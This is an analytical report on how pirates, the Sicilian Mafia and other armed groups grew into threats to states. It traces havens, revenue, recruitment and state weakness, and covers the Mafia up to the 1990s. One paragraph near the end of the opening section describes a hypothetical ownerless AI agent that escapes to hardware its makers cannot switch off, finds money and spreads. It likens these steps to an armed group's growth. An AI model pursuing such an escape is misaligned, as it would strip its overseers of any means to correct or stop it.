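# Insurgencies and criminal organizations that grew from nuisance to state-threatening power

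## What it means for an armed group to threaten a state

Armed groups that answer to no government range from street gangs of a dozen members to organizations that have run large cities. Scholars usually divide them into insurgencies, which fight a government for political control, and criminal organizations, which use violence to make money. Pirates fit neither category neatly. Many armed groups only ever trouble the local police. A few have taken territory from a state, picked its officials or made it change its laws, some of them after years in which the government regarded them as a nuisance.

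What follows draws on seven groups or families of groups: the Atlantic pirates of the early eighteenth century; the Sicilian Mafia; the Medellín cartel, which exported cocaine from Colombia; the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a Marxist guerrilla army; the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC, "First Command of the Capital"), a Brazilian prison gang that became a trafficking organisation; the Mexican drug cartels; and the Islamic State, the jihadist group that declared a caliphate in Iraq and Syria.

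### What each kind of group wants

The US Government's *Guide to the Analysis of Insurgency* (2012), a handbook for intelligence analysts, defines insurgency as a long political and military struggle to undermine or displace a government's legitimacy and to control some or all of a territory's resources. Most insurgents want control of a population or a piece of land, which, according to the guide, distinguishes them from purely terrorist organizations. Revolutionaries want a new political order, separatists want one region, and reformists only want the government to change its policies. But typical insurgents, including the FARC and the Islamic State, want to replace the state in at least part of its territory.

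A criminal organization wants the state to leave it alone. The political scientist Barnes writes in *Criminal Politics* (2017) that such groups do not try to replace the state or break away from it. A trafficker has good reason to keep the state, since he needs the roads, ports, banks and stable currency that other people's taxes pay for, though he could do without the police and judges. The Sicilian Mafia coexisted with the state in this way. Barnes cites the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who traced the Mafia's origins to a demand for private protection in the mid-nineteenth century, when formal property rights were replacing feudal institutions and the new Italian state was still struggling to impose its law.

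Pirates want to stay out of the state's reach. They work where warships are unlikely to appear, and they have no population to govern. But they need somewhere to repair their ships and someone to buy their cargo, so even pirates depend on a stretch of coast and the people who live there.

Aims are hard to observe and often mixed, which weakens this way of sorting groups. The guide's own category of "commercialist" insurgencies, whose members seek political power only as a means to wealth, would describe a cartel running a town about as well as it describes any rebel army. Barnes goes further and argues that political scientists have no good grounds for separating criminal from political violence. He points out that since the end of the Cold War many rebel groups have turned to looting, resource extraction and drugs, while governments have allied with criminals, as the Guatemalan military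 did during the country's civil war. He also thinks the division has distorted research. In ten leading political science journals, he found 19 articles on organized crime published since 2000, compared with 799 on civil war, insurgency and terrorism.

Barnes bases part of his case on death counts, but they don't settle whether organized crime kills more people than war. Between 2007 and 2012, wars and terrorist attacks directly killed about 70,000 people a year, while homicides outside conflict zones killed about 377,000 a year. Organized crime was responsible for only some of those homicides. Barnes cites United Nations estimates that it accounted for 26 percent of violent deaths in eleven countries of the Americas and 14 percent in six Asian countries. If the share from the Americas held for all 377,000 homicides, organized crime would kill about 98,000 people a year, more than war and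 terrorism, but at the Asian share it would kill about 53,000, fewer than they do.

Barnes is probably right that the two kinds of violence overlap, but distinguishing them by aims is still useful because a group's aims affect what a government can offer it. A government can often keep a cartel quiet by ignoring its crimes, but this doesn't work with a movement that wants to govern.

### Territory, offices and laws

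In this report, an armed group has state-threatening power if it can hold territory against a state, decide who holds office in it, or force it to change its laws. This definition depends only on what a group can do, so it applies to insurgents, traffickers and pirates alike, without requiring guesses about their motives.

An armed group holds territory against a state when the state cannot retake it without greater losses or expense than it is willing to accept. The Islamic State clearly met this standard in Mosul, a city that Iraqi troops had fled. Criminal governance, the term researchers use when a criminal group makes rules, collects taxes and settles disputes for people who are not its members, falls short of it. In many cities a gang taxes shopkeepers and punishes thieves, but the police can still drive in whenever they choose.

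Other cases are less clear. Barnes describes Complexo da Maré, a cluster of favelas (poor, largely self-built neighbourhoods) in Rio de Janeiro that trafficking gangs had dominated since the 1980s. In June 2003 the state of Rio opened a military police battalion there, and helicopters dropped 60,000 pamphlets announcing that peace was coming. More than a decade later the gangs were still in charge. On a strict reading they fail the territory test, because the state could station a battalion there, but a resident deciding whose rules to obey might reasonably have concluded that the gangs controlled the area.

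A group meets the offices test if it decides who holds office, by delivering votes, paying for campaigns or killing rival candidates. The classic example is the Sicilian Mafia, which delivered votes to politicians without closing any part of Sicily to the Italian police. Bribery alone does not meet the test, because a trafficker who pays a judge buys a decision from someone whom other people appointed.

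The laws test likewise excludes ordinary corruption. If customs officers ignore a shipment, the law against it still stands. A group passes the test when it pressures lawmakers into changing the law. Colombia's 1991 constitution banned the extradition of Colombian citizens, which the Medellín traffickers had demanded through a campaign of bombings, kidnappings and assassinations. The cartel never held a region of the country as the FARC did, and it was finished by the end of 1993 despite winning on extradition. It still counts as a threat to the state because passing one test is enough, even if the group doesn't last.

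Violence is therefore a poor measure of power. Barnes sorts relations between criminals and states into four arrangements: confrontation, where the two fight openly; enforcement-evasion, the usual pattern of police chasing and criminals hiding; alliance, where they cooperate; and integration, where it becomes hard to tell them apart. He does not claim to explain why a relationship takes one form or another. Combined with the three tests, though, his categories suggest that a group that chooses officials will tend to be in alliance or integration with the state, where there may be little shooting, so a government that watches the murder rate could miss the group entirely.

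### Four conditions for growth

Four conditions recur in the histories of the seven groups that grew to threaten a state: a safe haven, revenue, recruitment and state weakness. The US Government's guide covers all four among the signs of a developing insurgency. Its longer list also emphasizes grievance and group identity, which matter a great deal to rebels but less to cocaine exporters. This report counts both as part of recruitment.

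A **safe haven** is a place where a group can rest, organise and store wealth with little risk of attack by the state. Jungles, mountains, swamps, deserts and the far side of a border have all served as havens. According to the guide, dense cities increasingly do too. Above all, a haven gives a group time, and a beaten group that can withdraw to one may recover. Atlantic pirates had a haven at Nassau in the Bahamas, where they could refit their ships and spend their money.

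An armed group needs **revenue** to feed its fighters, buy weapons and pay officials. The guide mentions robbery, kidnapping, protection rackets, drugs, "revolutionary taxes", gifts from emigrants, and the plunder of timber or diamonds. A source's value depends on how much it yields and whether the state can cut it off. An army that lives on a foreign sponsor's money can lose all its income if the sponsor stops paying, whereas the FARC taxed coca, the plant used to make cocaine, and farmers kept growing it.

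An armed group needs a supply of people who have reasons to join and few better options. The guide lists several sources of recruits, including a large population of young people, unemployment, refugees from a neighbouring war, and policies that penalise one religion, tribe or region. A group may also use threats to make people who would never volunteer carry messages for it. The PCC recruited in Brazil's prisons, where the courts kept sending new inmates.

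State weakness is a lack of state capacity, which is the ability to tax, police, judge and govern throughout a state's territory. The guide's indicators of weakness include a failure to provide security, justice or schooling, and inept or corrupt security forces, especially the police, because the public meets them most often. Sicily in the decades after Italian unification is one example.

*State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable*, an essay on research into civil war, argues that a state's various capacities do not form one coherent syndrome and that scholars should study the effects of each separately. Colombia, for example, could hold elections and run a central bank while large parts of its countryside had no police station. When a government loses ground to an armed group, it helps to ask which capacity was missing and where, rather than attribute everything to "weakness."

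The four conditions also overlap. A haven is often just a place the state lacks the capacity to control, and money attracts recruits. The conditions are therefore better used to organize questions than treated as separate causes whose effects can be added up.

They also leave out the government's response, which may matter more than any of them. According to the US Government's guide, the official reaction in the early stages is perhaps the most important influence on whether a movement becomes an insurgency. The group is then small, disorganised and vulnerable, so officials are likely either to dismiss it, which leaves it free to organise, or to crack down so broadly that they drive bystanders to support it. Governments frequently attribute the first attacks to bandits or ordinary criminals. All seven groups went through a nuisance phase, a period in which the government treated them as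 a manageable problem rather than a rival.

### Growth as gains minus losses

An armed group grows over any period in which it recruits more members than it loses to death, arrest and departure. It can therefore keep growing even while the police arrest many of its members.

*Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope, 2023) models how the size of each Mexican cartel changes. It estimates that in 2021 the cartels recruited 19,300 people, lost 6,500 in fighting with one another and lost 5,700 to arrest. They therefore grew by roughly 7,000 members, although their losses alone might have suggested they were in trouble. If the state had arrested twice as many members and nothing else had changed, the cartels would still have grown by more than 1,000.

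Because there are no cartel membership lists, Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimated membership from homicides, missing persons and arrests. They assumed that cartel members made up 10 percent of the dead and missing and 5 percent of those arrested. Different shares would give different totals, so the individual figures deserve less confidence than the overall account, which is useful because it explains how a government can report record arrests year after year while the group it is fighting grows.

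Each condition affects how many members a group gains or loses. A haven lowers deaths and arrests. Revenue pays for recruits and gives existing members a reason to stay. A weak state makes fewer arrests, and where it offers young people little, it probably also adds to the supply of recruits. A new insurgency has to attack to show that it exists and to attract supporters, but every attack exposes it to the security forces while it is still weak. The US Government's guide calls this stage the most dangerous for insurgents. A group of forty may not recover from losing ten members in a month, but the same loss would barely affect a group of ten thousand.

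Membership alone doesn't make a group powerful, however. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues counted 150 active cartels in Mexico in 2020. Most were small and confined to a single place, and many of those could double in size without troubling the federal government. An account of a group's membership shows whether it is likely to survive and expand, but its ability to take a city or choose a mayor depends on how it uses its people and money.

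### Why these seven

The seven cases cover all three kinds of group and about three centuries, on land and at sea, under empires, dictatorships and democracies. Their outcomes also differ. Navies and colonial courts suppressed the pirates, for example, while the PCC and the Mexican cartels still operate. Finding the same condition in such different cases would be some reason to take it seriously. The pirates are the most doubtful fit for the definition, since for much of their time at Nassau hardly anyone was trying to take it from them.

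This report includes all seven cases because they grew, so inferring the causes of success from them alone risks survivorship bias. Some insurgencies die out early, and they may also have had havens, money and willing recruits. The seven histories can suggest causes and show in detail how each one worked, but they cannot establish that a haven or a drug trade produces state-threatening power.

Researchers now ask the same question about ownerless AI agents, AI systems that would run and pay for their own computing without any person or organisation controlling them. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, describes an agent that moves to hardware its makers cannot switch off, finds money and spreads to other machines.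 These steps closely resemble an armed group's haven, revenue and recruitment. AI systems have already broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers, but a full escape of this kind remains hypothetical, as Sourbut makes clear in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026).

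## Atlantic pirates and their havens, 1713 to 1726

Britain's war with France and Spain over the Spanish succession ended in 1713, and within two years the Royal Navy had shrunk from 49,860 men to 13,475. Privateers, private ships licensed to rob enemy merchant ships, lost their licences, so their crews were looking for work in the same ports as the discharged sailors. *Under the Banner of King Death* (Rediker, 1981) found that merchant seamen earned 45 to 50 shillings a month in 1708 and about half that in 1713. Virginia merchants warned the Admiralty that year to expect pirates.

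The great surge in piracy came only in 1716. A short post-war boom had given some of the discharged sailors work until late 1715, when trade slumped. Unemployment explains only part of the surge, because most men who turned pirate were already working on merchant ships and volunteered when pirates captured their ships. The glut of sailors probably contributed more by holding down pay and letting captains treat their crews more harshly than by leaving men without work.

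Rediker estimates that 4,500 to 5,500 men, nearly all English-speaking, worked as pirates between 1716 and 1726, with up to 2,400 active at once. He found references to 79 crews and multiplied by an average crew of about 80, then allowed for men who served in more than one crew. A total for ships taken would be much less reliable, since evidence on most voyages is fragmentary. One well-documented crew plundered 21 vessels on the West African coast alone.

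### Nassau

The Crown had stopped governing or defending the Bahamas, and from 1716 hundreds of pirates gathered there. Nassau, on the island of New Providence, had a harbour at least 24 feet deep with room for hundreds of ships. According to CSP Historical's *"The Strongest Man Carries the Day," Life in New Providence, 1716-1717* (2015), only the navy's smaller vessels could enter it. The town also lay close to the Caribbean trade routes, among shallows and empty islets where a sloop could hide.

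Nassau gave pirates shelter and a place to meet. Crews exchanged men there, and split when they grew too large or quarrelled. Rediker places more than 70 percent of the decade's pirates in two lines of connected crews, one of which began with Captain Benjamin Hornigold and the Bahamas rendezvous. Pirates also refused to attack one another, which spared them the losses that Mexican cartels inflict on each other every year.

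Most historians now regard the "pirate republic" that popular histories describe in the Bahamas as a myth, National Geographic reports, and the pirates had in any case bribed the local authorities. But one official complained in 1718 that the pirates there "already esteem themselves a community," and others feared that pirates might found a commonwealth in some uninhabited region where no power could dislodge them.

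### How a voyage paid

*From the Caribbean to Craignish* (Wilson, 2018) reconstructs one pirate voyage from the confessions of nineteen of its crew. In September 1718, thirteen men mutinied off Hispaniola aboard the *Buck*, a 75-ton trading sloop with six guns, and sailed on under Howell Davies. Pirate crews often got their first ship by mutiny because small traders carried few men to overpower. However, Rediker thinks that fewer than 5 percent of pirates began as mutineers.

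At first the mutineers robbed small vessels around Hispaniola, mostly for food and supplies. After five or six weeks they crossed to Maio, an undefended salt island in the Cape Verdes, where they seized a larger ship. In the Gambia River they destroyed a fort of the Royal African Company, an English slave-trading company, and mounted nine to twelve of its cannons on their ship. Farther along the coast they moved to a frigate with about 32 guns. They captured 21 vessels off West Africa, released 15 after plundering them, burned three and kept three.

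Captured ships also supplied men. Some joined willingly and others under threat, and it is often impossible to tell which, because any pirate on trial had reason to claim that his shipmates had forced him. Sailors on slave ships were especially willing. A naval captain sent to Africa in 1720 described the seamen there as "ripe for piracy." By the second half of 1719, the thirteen mutineers had become a crew of 100 to 130.

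After Davies's death, the crew elected Bartholomew Roberts captain and then crossed to Brazil. There they found a Portuguese treasure fleet of 42 ships guarded by two warships and carried off a 400-ton vessel with gold worth £16,000 to £18,000.

Each crew agreed on written articles at the start of a voyage, which set out how to divide the plunder. The captain and the quartermaster (an elected officer who handled rations and disputes) took between one and a half and two shares each. Gunners, carpenters and other skilled men took slightly more than one, and everyone else took one. Part of the plunder went into a fund for men who lost an eye or a limb. An even split of the Brazilian gold would have given each man roughly £120 to £180, or eight to twelve years' pay for a merchant seaman on 25 shillings a month. Few crews did nearly as well, and Wilson knows of only two other prizes on that scale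 in the period, both from the Indian Ocean.

Pirate crews could vote out their captain, who had unquestioned authority only in a chase or a fight. Rediker reads this as a rebellion by poor sailors against the brutal discipline of merchant ships. The pirates' habit of asking captured crews how their captain had treated them supports his reading. Wilson objects that such accounts make pirates look more cut off from colonial society than they were. His objection matters more for explaining how piracy grew, because pirates had little use for gold and calico they could not get ashore.

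### Buyers and protectors

Seventeenth-century pirates had many supporters on land. *A Lot of What Is Known about Pirates Is Not True* (Humanities, 2017), by the historian Mark Hanna, describes how more than a hundred residents of East Jersey attacked a courthouse in 1701 to free Moses Butterworth, who had sailed with the pirate William Kidd. They held the colony's governor prisoner for four days. Their leaders came from the local establishment, and colonists like them had bought stolen goods, married their daughters to pirates, or resented royal interference. Another pirate, James Brown, married the daughter of Pennsylvania's governor and received a seat in the colony's assembly.

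This support weakened from the late 1690s. Parliament tightened its control of colonial law and administration, and colonial merchants gained legal access to trades that chartered companies had monopolised, above all the African slave trade. Pirates were also now robbing the ships of these merchants, whom they had once supplied with goods that were hard to get otherwise.

Hanna concludes that most colonial communities turned against piracy. Wilson accepts this for the main ports but argues that much of the trade with pirates moved to places that officials weren't watching. In 1719, private British traders at Sierra Leone sent boats out to the pirate ships and brought back goods and liquor. The Portuguese governor of Príncipe, an island off West Africa, let Davies buy provisions although he at least suspected that Davies was a pirate. The two sides quarrelled, possibly over payment, and the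 islanders killed Davies. Some residents of Jamaica reportedly supplied pirates off the coast of Honduras while planters paid £5,000 a year or more for ships to guard against them.

This trade seems to have been real, but nobody can measure it. Many of the reports come from officials and merchants who wanted to discredit local rivals, and some of the traders had no choice but to deal with pirates. The trade was a poor substitute for an open port, because a crew could no longer count on finding a buyer, and the traders it did find charged exorbitant prices for supplies.

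### The suppression

Until 1700 colonial governors generally had to send accused pirates to England for trial. That year Parliament let special courts try them in the colonies without a jury, which mattered in places where jurors might have bought goods from the accused. Some colonies still used juries, as when Captain Stede Bonnet and 33 of his men were tried in Charleston in 1718.

The Crown next tried a pardon, which George I offered in September 1717 and which stayed open in one form or another until July 1719. Many pirates suspected a trick because the pardon covered only crimes committed at certain times and in certain places. Governors also could not grant it without a special commission, according to *1717–1718 Acts of Grace*, and some pirates in Bermuda refused to surrender unless they could keep their plunder. Rediker judges that the pardons largely failed. The mutineers on the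 *Buck*, for example, were reportedly pardoned pirates from Nassau. But the policy may have worked better than it appears, because relapses left records, while pardoned men who went back to fishing usually left none.

Woodes Rogers, a former privateer, reached Nassau in July 1718 with a royal commission to bring the Bahamas under control. His expedition was a joint venture of the state and private investors. It largely succeeded in the islands, but many of the pirates left for the inlets of the Carolinas and the coast of Africa.

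Naval patrols achieved less than their reputation suggests. Large warships could not follow sloops over shoals, and their captains' information was usually out of date. The lieutenant commanding HMS *Swift* at Jamaica had lost so many men that he had to borrow sailors to raise his anchor, according to HistoryNet. In 1722 the navy had about 24 ships protecting trade against pirates, yet Wilson's *Introduction* (2021) to his book on the subject credits them with one direct success that year. It was a major success, in which Captain Chaloner Ogle caught Roberts's crew off West Africa and Roberts died in the fight. A court hanged 52 of his men.

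London was also selective about which trades it defended. Mewett (2023), in *Suppressing Piracy in the Early Eighteenth Century*, a review of Wilson's book, stresses that ministers acted most reliably when pirates hurt merchants with influence in Parliament. In 1722, the East India Company obtained four large warships for the Indian Ocean. This was the biggest anti-piracy operation of the period, but the ships met no pirates. Colonial governments hired sloops to fill some of the gaps in protection. The expedition that killed Edward Teach (Blackbeard) in 1718 combined naval and local forces under the authority of Virginia's governor, Alexander Spotswood.

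Meanwhile, officials hanged more pirates, including 23 in Charleston in 1718 and 26 in Newport, Rhode Island, in 1723. They left bodies in chains where passing crews would see them. In all, they hanged at least 400 pirates, and probably 500 to 600, between 1716 and 1726.

### What ended the surge

Rediker's estimates of the number of active pirates help to narrow down the causes.

| Period | Active pirates |
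|---|---|
| 1716–1718 | 1,800–2,400 |
| 1719–1722 | 1,500–2,000 |
| 1723–1726 | 1,000–1,500, falling below 200 |

Piracy declined modestly after the pardon and the loss of Nassau, and collapsed only after 1722. Rediker attributes much of the collapse to the executions and to a campaign of sermons and pamphlets against piracy. He rules out the possibility that sailors found better work. Wages hardly moved, and the navy had already employed some 20,000 men in 1719 and 1720, when pirates were still numerous.

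Executions alone cannot account for the decline in piracy, however. By his own figures, hanging killed roughly one pirate in ten. Disease, shipwreck and battle killed others, but many must have quit, and new men must have stopped joining. If executions were the main cause of the decline, they worked by frightening people, and the effect of that fear is hard to separate from everything else that was making piracy less attractive by then.

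Hanna attributes the decline to colonial elites turning against piracy, but that turn began some twenty years before the surge. In his view, it produced the pirates of these years, who had little hope of ever settling on land and therefore attacked their own nation's ships. Wilson (2017), in *Pirates, Merchants, and Imperial Authority in the British Atlantic, 1716-1726*, summarises work by Arne Bialuschewski that likewise attributes the decline to pirates' lack of access to colonial markets. Wilson himself does not choose a single cause. He argues that even patrols and guard ships that caught nobody helped to deter pirates.

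The loss of friendly ports was probably the most important factor, although it did not prevent the surge. Davies's crew spent about a year collecting food, men and guns that an earlier captain could have arranged in a colonial harbour, and each capture risked meeting a warship or leaving a witness. Losing the ports also made retirement dangerous. Nassau offset some of these problems for about two years. After 1718 no comparable base replaced it so close to the main trade routes, and crews facing patrols and hangings had fewer places to go. But these measures overlapped within a few years, so the evidence cannot show how piracy would have fared under any one of them alone.

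### Why no crew took a state

Pirates could intimidate governments. In 1720 Roberts burned ships at Basseterre, on St Kitts, to avenge pirates hanged on neighbouring Nevis. When he threatened Virginia, the colony mounted nearly sixty cannons along its coast. Bermuda's lieutenant governor complained in 1724 that he could hardly get evidence for a trial, because residents feared that pirates would retaliate against their ships.

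The pirates never became powerful enough to threaten a state. They held Nassau only until the Crown made a serious attempt to recover it. They bribed officials but did not choose them, and the laws on piracy became harsher.

Pirates were vulnerable largely because of how they lived. They produced nothing and relied on a steady supply of merchant ships for both plunder and recruits. They made repairs and sold their cargo in ports and markets that other people controlled and could close, as colonial merchants did once piracy cost them more than it brought in. The crews were also scattered across several seas, and Rediker found that they never developed a reliable way to combine their strength or replace their losses.

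Success could also break up a crew. Most of the pirates who captured the Brazilian gold wanted to go home, whereas an insurgent movement might have spent it on weapons and men. Roberts sailed on with about forty of them. Most of the others left with Walter Kennedy, an Irish sailor who had been with the crew since the *Buck*, and soon began to disperse. In February 1720 forty-two of them, heading for Ireland, ran their ship aground in a Scottish loch and set off along several roads. The authorities hanged ten of those men, and nineteen were never caught.

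## The Sicilian Mafia and the Italian state, 1860s to the 1990s

Sicilian mafiosi lived among the people they sold protection to, many of whom could get it from nobody else. Before 1812 the island's barons had largely run their own estates and kept armed men to police them. A new constitution that year abolished their feudal privileges and their duty to keep order. Many barons leased their land to *gabellotti*, who hired guards and sublet the land to peasants. The gabellotti often chose local brigands as guards, because a former brigand could keep his old companions away.

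*Origins of the Sicilian Mafia* (Dimico, Isopi and Olsson, 2017) traces the Mafia to these arrangements, which outlasted Italian unification because the new government could not enforce the law in Sicily. Landowners without a guard had to pay to get stolen livestock back. The economist Oriana Bandiera has argued that each landowner who bought protection made his neighbours more likely targets, so they needed protection too.

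Protection easily turned into extortion, since the men selling it could create the danger themselves. In 1872 a Dr Galati, who owned a lemon grove outside Palermo, wrote that a "man of honour" was using violence to make him sell it. The interior minister asked Palermo's police chief for a report, and two parliamentary inquiries followed.

### Lemons and drought

The state was weak throughout Sicily, but only some towns had a Mafia, so state weakness alone cannot explain where it began. Dimico and colleagues attribute the difference to lemon growing. Demand for lemons grew after the Royal Navy adopted lemon juice against scurvy in the 1790s, and exports of juice from Messina rose from 740 barrels in 1837 to 20,707 in 1850. One Sicilian mayor put the profit on a thousand lemon plants at 14,000 lire, compared with 50 lire on a thousand vines.

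Lemon growers were also easy to threaten. They had spent heavily on irrigation and waited years for their trees to mature, and a thief could pick several hundred lemons in one night. Mafiosi guarded the groves and helped enforce deals between growers and the brokers who sold to exporters. A fruit on top of the gate showed that the crop was sold and under Mafia protection.

Dimico and colleagues tested the idea using a parliamentary inquiry of 1881–1886 that asked local judges to name the most common crime in their district and its causes. Judges pointed to the Mafia in 51 of 143 towns. Towns where citrus was a main crop were about 20 percentage points more likely to be among these, after allowing for other crops, sulphur mining and land policy. Growers might have planted lemons where they already had protection, so the researchers also predicted citrus growing from the length of each town's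 frost-free season. Using these predictions raised the estimate to 54 points.

The larger figure is less reliable, because towns without frost may differ in other ways, such as being closer to the coast and its harbours. The judges' answers are also a crude measure, since a town could have mafiosi but a worse problem with cattle thieves. However, a police officer's map of the Mafia in 1900 also shows more of it where the land suited citrus. Other researchers have found links with sulphur exports and the break-up of large estates. In all three explanations, owners had valuable property and no police to protect it.

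By 1900 the Mafia was active in towns where it had not been in the 1880s. *Weak States* (Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca, 2020) attributes part of this spread to a severe drought in 1893. Peasants in the worst-hit places were more likely to form *Fasci*, socialist leagues that demanded better terms from landowners. Landowners, estate managers and local politicians turned to mafiosi to fight the leagues. The paper uses rainfall in 1893 to predict where leagues formed, and finds that the Mafia was stronger in those places in 1900. Rainfall in other years had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the Mafia was stronger there because dry towns differed in some other way.

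They then used the same differences in rainfall to estimate how the Mafia affected the towns it entered. A stronger Mafia in 1900 led to lower literacy, fewer public services and less political competition in the following decades. Some of the damage was still visible in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, though parts of that evidence are weaker. The method assumes that the drought strengthened the Mafia only through the leagues. Hunger could also have increased theft, and with it the demand for guards, so the link between the drought and the Mafia is more certain than the leagues' role in it.

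### Votes and building permits

Some of the people who hired mafiosi against the leagues also ran local politics. *Maxiprocesso, quarant'anni dopo* (Dino, 2026) describes how politicians of the period enlisted Mafia bosses to deliver the votes of whole neighbourhoods in return for protection and favours. The arrangement lapsed under Mussolini, whose prefect Cesare Mori began a harsh campaign against the Mafia in 1925. Dino regards the campaign as largely propaganda and writes that the regime hurriedly removed Mori when his investigations went too deep. Enough bosses survived to resume business after the war.

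Many mafiosi first backed a movement for Sicilian independence, then moved to the Christian Democrats, the leading party in Italian governments from 1946 to 1992. Calogero Vizzini, the boss of Villalba, joined the party in 1947. In 1949 he told a journalist that private individuals have to sort things out where the state is absent or too weak.

De Feo and De Luca (2017), in *Mafia in the ballot box*, estimated how many votes the Mafia delivered. They compared Christian Democratic results in 370 Sicilian municipalities over twelve parliamentary elections, using a 1987 police list of 80 municipalities where Mafia families were based. Mafia towns might have favoured the party anyway, so the researchers examined how results changed when the Communists gained ground in the rest of Italy. A Sicilian vote then mattered more to the Christian Democrats, and they should have been willing to offer more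 in return for it.

As the Communists closed the gap, the Christian Democrats gained about 13 percentage points more in Mafia municipalities than elsewhere in Sicily. De Feo and De Luca based this estimate on where the Mafia had been in 1900, because postwar politics could have affected where it was strong later. The same test on Senate elections found no statistically significant effect. De Feo and De Luca attribute this to the Senate's different voting rules, under which an extra Sicilian vote could not make up for one lost in Milan.

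The Mafia could help politicians build careers in Sicily, and in that sense it passed the offices test. But it could not choose Italy's government. Sicily had about 9 percent of the country's population, so even a 13-point gain across the island would have raised the party's national share by little more than one point.

Mafiosi wanted contracts in return. Leonardo Messina, a mafioso who turned informer, told parliament that public works were the ultimate goal. De Feo and De Luca found that construction's share of the workforce also grew more in Mafia towns when elections became more competitive, although this is only indirect evidence of a reward. The exchange was more visible in Palermo. Salvo Lima and Vito Ciancimino, Christian Democrats with close ties to the Mafia, built their careers on the city council in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the city issued thousands of building permits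 that benefited Mafia families. Construction covered much of the citrus plain around the city, in what Italians call the Sack of Palermo.

The Mafia's connections extended into national politics. An appeal court found that Giulio Andreotti, seven times prime minister, had maintained friendly relations with mafiosi until the spring of 1980. The statute of limitations had expired for that period, and the court acquitted him of the charges about later years.

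### Heroin and the war on officials

During the 1970s Mafia families made large profits by shipping heroin to the United States. *E cadde Sua Eccellenza l'Omertà* (Dovizio, 2026) recounts how the magistrate Giovanni Falcone traced the money through banks in New York, Switzerland, Spain and Luxembourg. In 1981 a faction from the town of Corleone, led by Salvatore Riina, began a war to exterminate its rivals in Palermo, partly to control this trade. Falcone estimated that the war killed more than a thousand people.

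Riina's faction also killed officials who obstructed it. By De Feo and De Luca's count, the Mafia murdered 353 people outside its own ranks between the end of the Second World War and 1992, 175 of them in the 1980s. The victims included judges, police commanders and Piersanti Mattarella, the president of the Sicilian region. Dovizio thinks the bosses had learned from Italy's terrorist groups that violence could influence the state. Income from heroin probably made them bolder as well, because politicians could not cut it off.

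The killings ended much of the tolerance the Mafia had enjoyed. Pio La Torre, a Communist member of parliament, had proposed a law against Mafia association in 1980, and mafiosi murdered him in April 1982. That September they killed General Carlo Alberto dalla Chiesa, whom the government had sent to Palermo as prefect. Parliament passed the law ten days later. It became a crime to belong to a group that uses intimidation and the silence it produces to commit offences or to control businesses and public contracts. Prosecutors could now charge a boss with membership even if they could not tie him to a particular murder. The law also let the state confiscate Mafia property.

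### The maxi-trial

Palermo's chief investigating magistrate, Rocco Chinnici, had meanwhile formed a small group of magistrates that included Falcone and Paolo Borsellino. They shared what they knew and signed orders together, so that killing one of them would not stop a case. A car bomb killed Chinnici in July 1983, and the group carried on under Antonino Caponnetto.

In July 1984 Tommaso Buscetta, a trafficker on the losing side of the Mafia war, began talking to Falcone. His enemies had killed two of his sons and several other relatives. Buscetta described a single organisation whose members called it Cosa Nostra ("our thing"), with an initiation oath, local families and a commission of bosses at the top. Leonardo Vitale, a minor mafioso, had told the police much of this in 1973, but they did not believe him and he spent ten years in an asylum. The magistrates checked Buscetta's account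 against bank records, wiretaps and other informers.

The trial opened on 10 February 1986 in a fortified courtroom beside Palermo's Ucciardone prison. According to a document of the Camera dei Deputati, Italy's lower house of parliament, 476 people were sent to trial, although Riina and others were still in hiding. The judges separated some cases, which left 460 defendants. They deliberated for 35 days and gave their verdict on 16 December 1987, acquitting 114 people and sentencing 19 to life in prison.

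Historians disagree on the number of convictions. Dino gives 338, De Feo and De Luca give 342, and Dovizio gives 346. Only Dovizio's figure adds up to 460 with the acquittals. The first two sources put the prison terms at about 2,665 years in total, excluding life sentences. Dovizio gives 2,265, which may be a misprint.

Bosses had expected their political friends to intervene. According to *The Quiet Payoff* (Carrozzo Magli, Righetto and Schiavone, 2025), when the politicians did not, Mafia leaders ordered voters to abandon the Christian Democrats at the 1987 election, and the party's share fell sharply in places the Mafia controlled. Riina still hoped the higher courts would help, as they had often freed convicted mafiosi. An appeal court reduced some of the sentences in December 1990, but on 30 January 1992 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, reversed most of those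 reductions and accepted Buscetta's account of a unified Cosa Nostra.

### The attacks of 1992 and 1993

Riina and the other bosses responded by killing the allies who had failed them and the magistrates who had beaten them. In March 1992 gunmen shot Salvo Lima. On 23 May a bomb under the motorway at Capaci, outside Palermo, killed Falcone, his wife and three bodyguards. On 19 July a car bomb killed Borsellino and five police officers outside his mother's home. In Dino's view, the trial had broken a pact between the state and the Mafia that had lasted more than half a century, and the bosses were looking for political partners to replace those they had lost.

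The murders outraged the public and led the state to treat mafiosi more harshly. The government extended article 41-bis of the prison law to them, which allowed it to isolate bosses who had been running their families from prison. Prisoners under this regime had few visits, which guards monitored. Isolation and long sentences gave members a strong reason to cooperate, and a 1991 law offered informers protection and shorter terms. Many followed Buscetta's example, including Baldassare Di Maggio, who helped the police find Riina. They arrested Riina in January 1993, after he had spent 23 years in hiding.

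The bosses still at large took the campaign to the mainland. In May 1993 a car bomb near the Uffizi gallery in Florence killed five people, and in July another killed five in Milan while two more damaged churches in Rome. The large-scale bombing then stopped, and under Bernardo Provenzano, Riina's successor, Cosa Nostra avoided attacks on the state. Courts in Florence convicted Mafia leaders and bombers, and the Court of Cassation ruled on the case in May 2002, in a judgment included in PAMI's *Le Istituzioni contro le mafie*.

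### What is known about the negotiations

Italians have argued for three decades over whether part of the state bargained with the Mafia to stop the attacks. In 1992, two officers of the Carabinieri, Italy's military police, met Vito Ciancimino and used him as a channel to Cosa Nostra. They said they wanted to catch fugitives and end the killing. In November 1993, the justice minister, Giovanni Conso, let the isolation orders on more than 300 prisoners expire. He said he had decided this alone, hoping to prevent more bombings, and denied any deal.

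Prosecutors in Palermo argued that the officers had helped blackmail the government by passing on the Mafia's threats. A court convicted them in 2018, an appeal court acquitted them in 2021, and the Court of Cassation made the acquittal final in 2023. The contacts happened, but prosecutors never proved that the officers committed a crime or that the government accepted terms. Conso's decision may have been a concession to violence even if nobody negotiated it. But the Mafia failed to overturn the laws against it. The 1982 law survived, and parliament made the isolation regime permanent in 2002.

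### Cosa Nostra now

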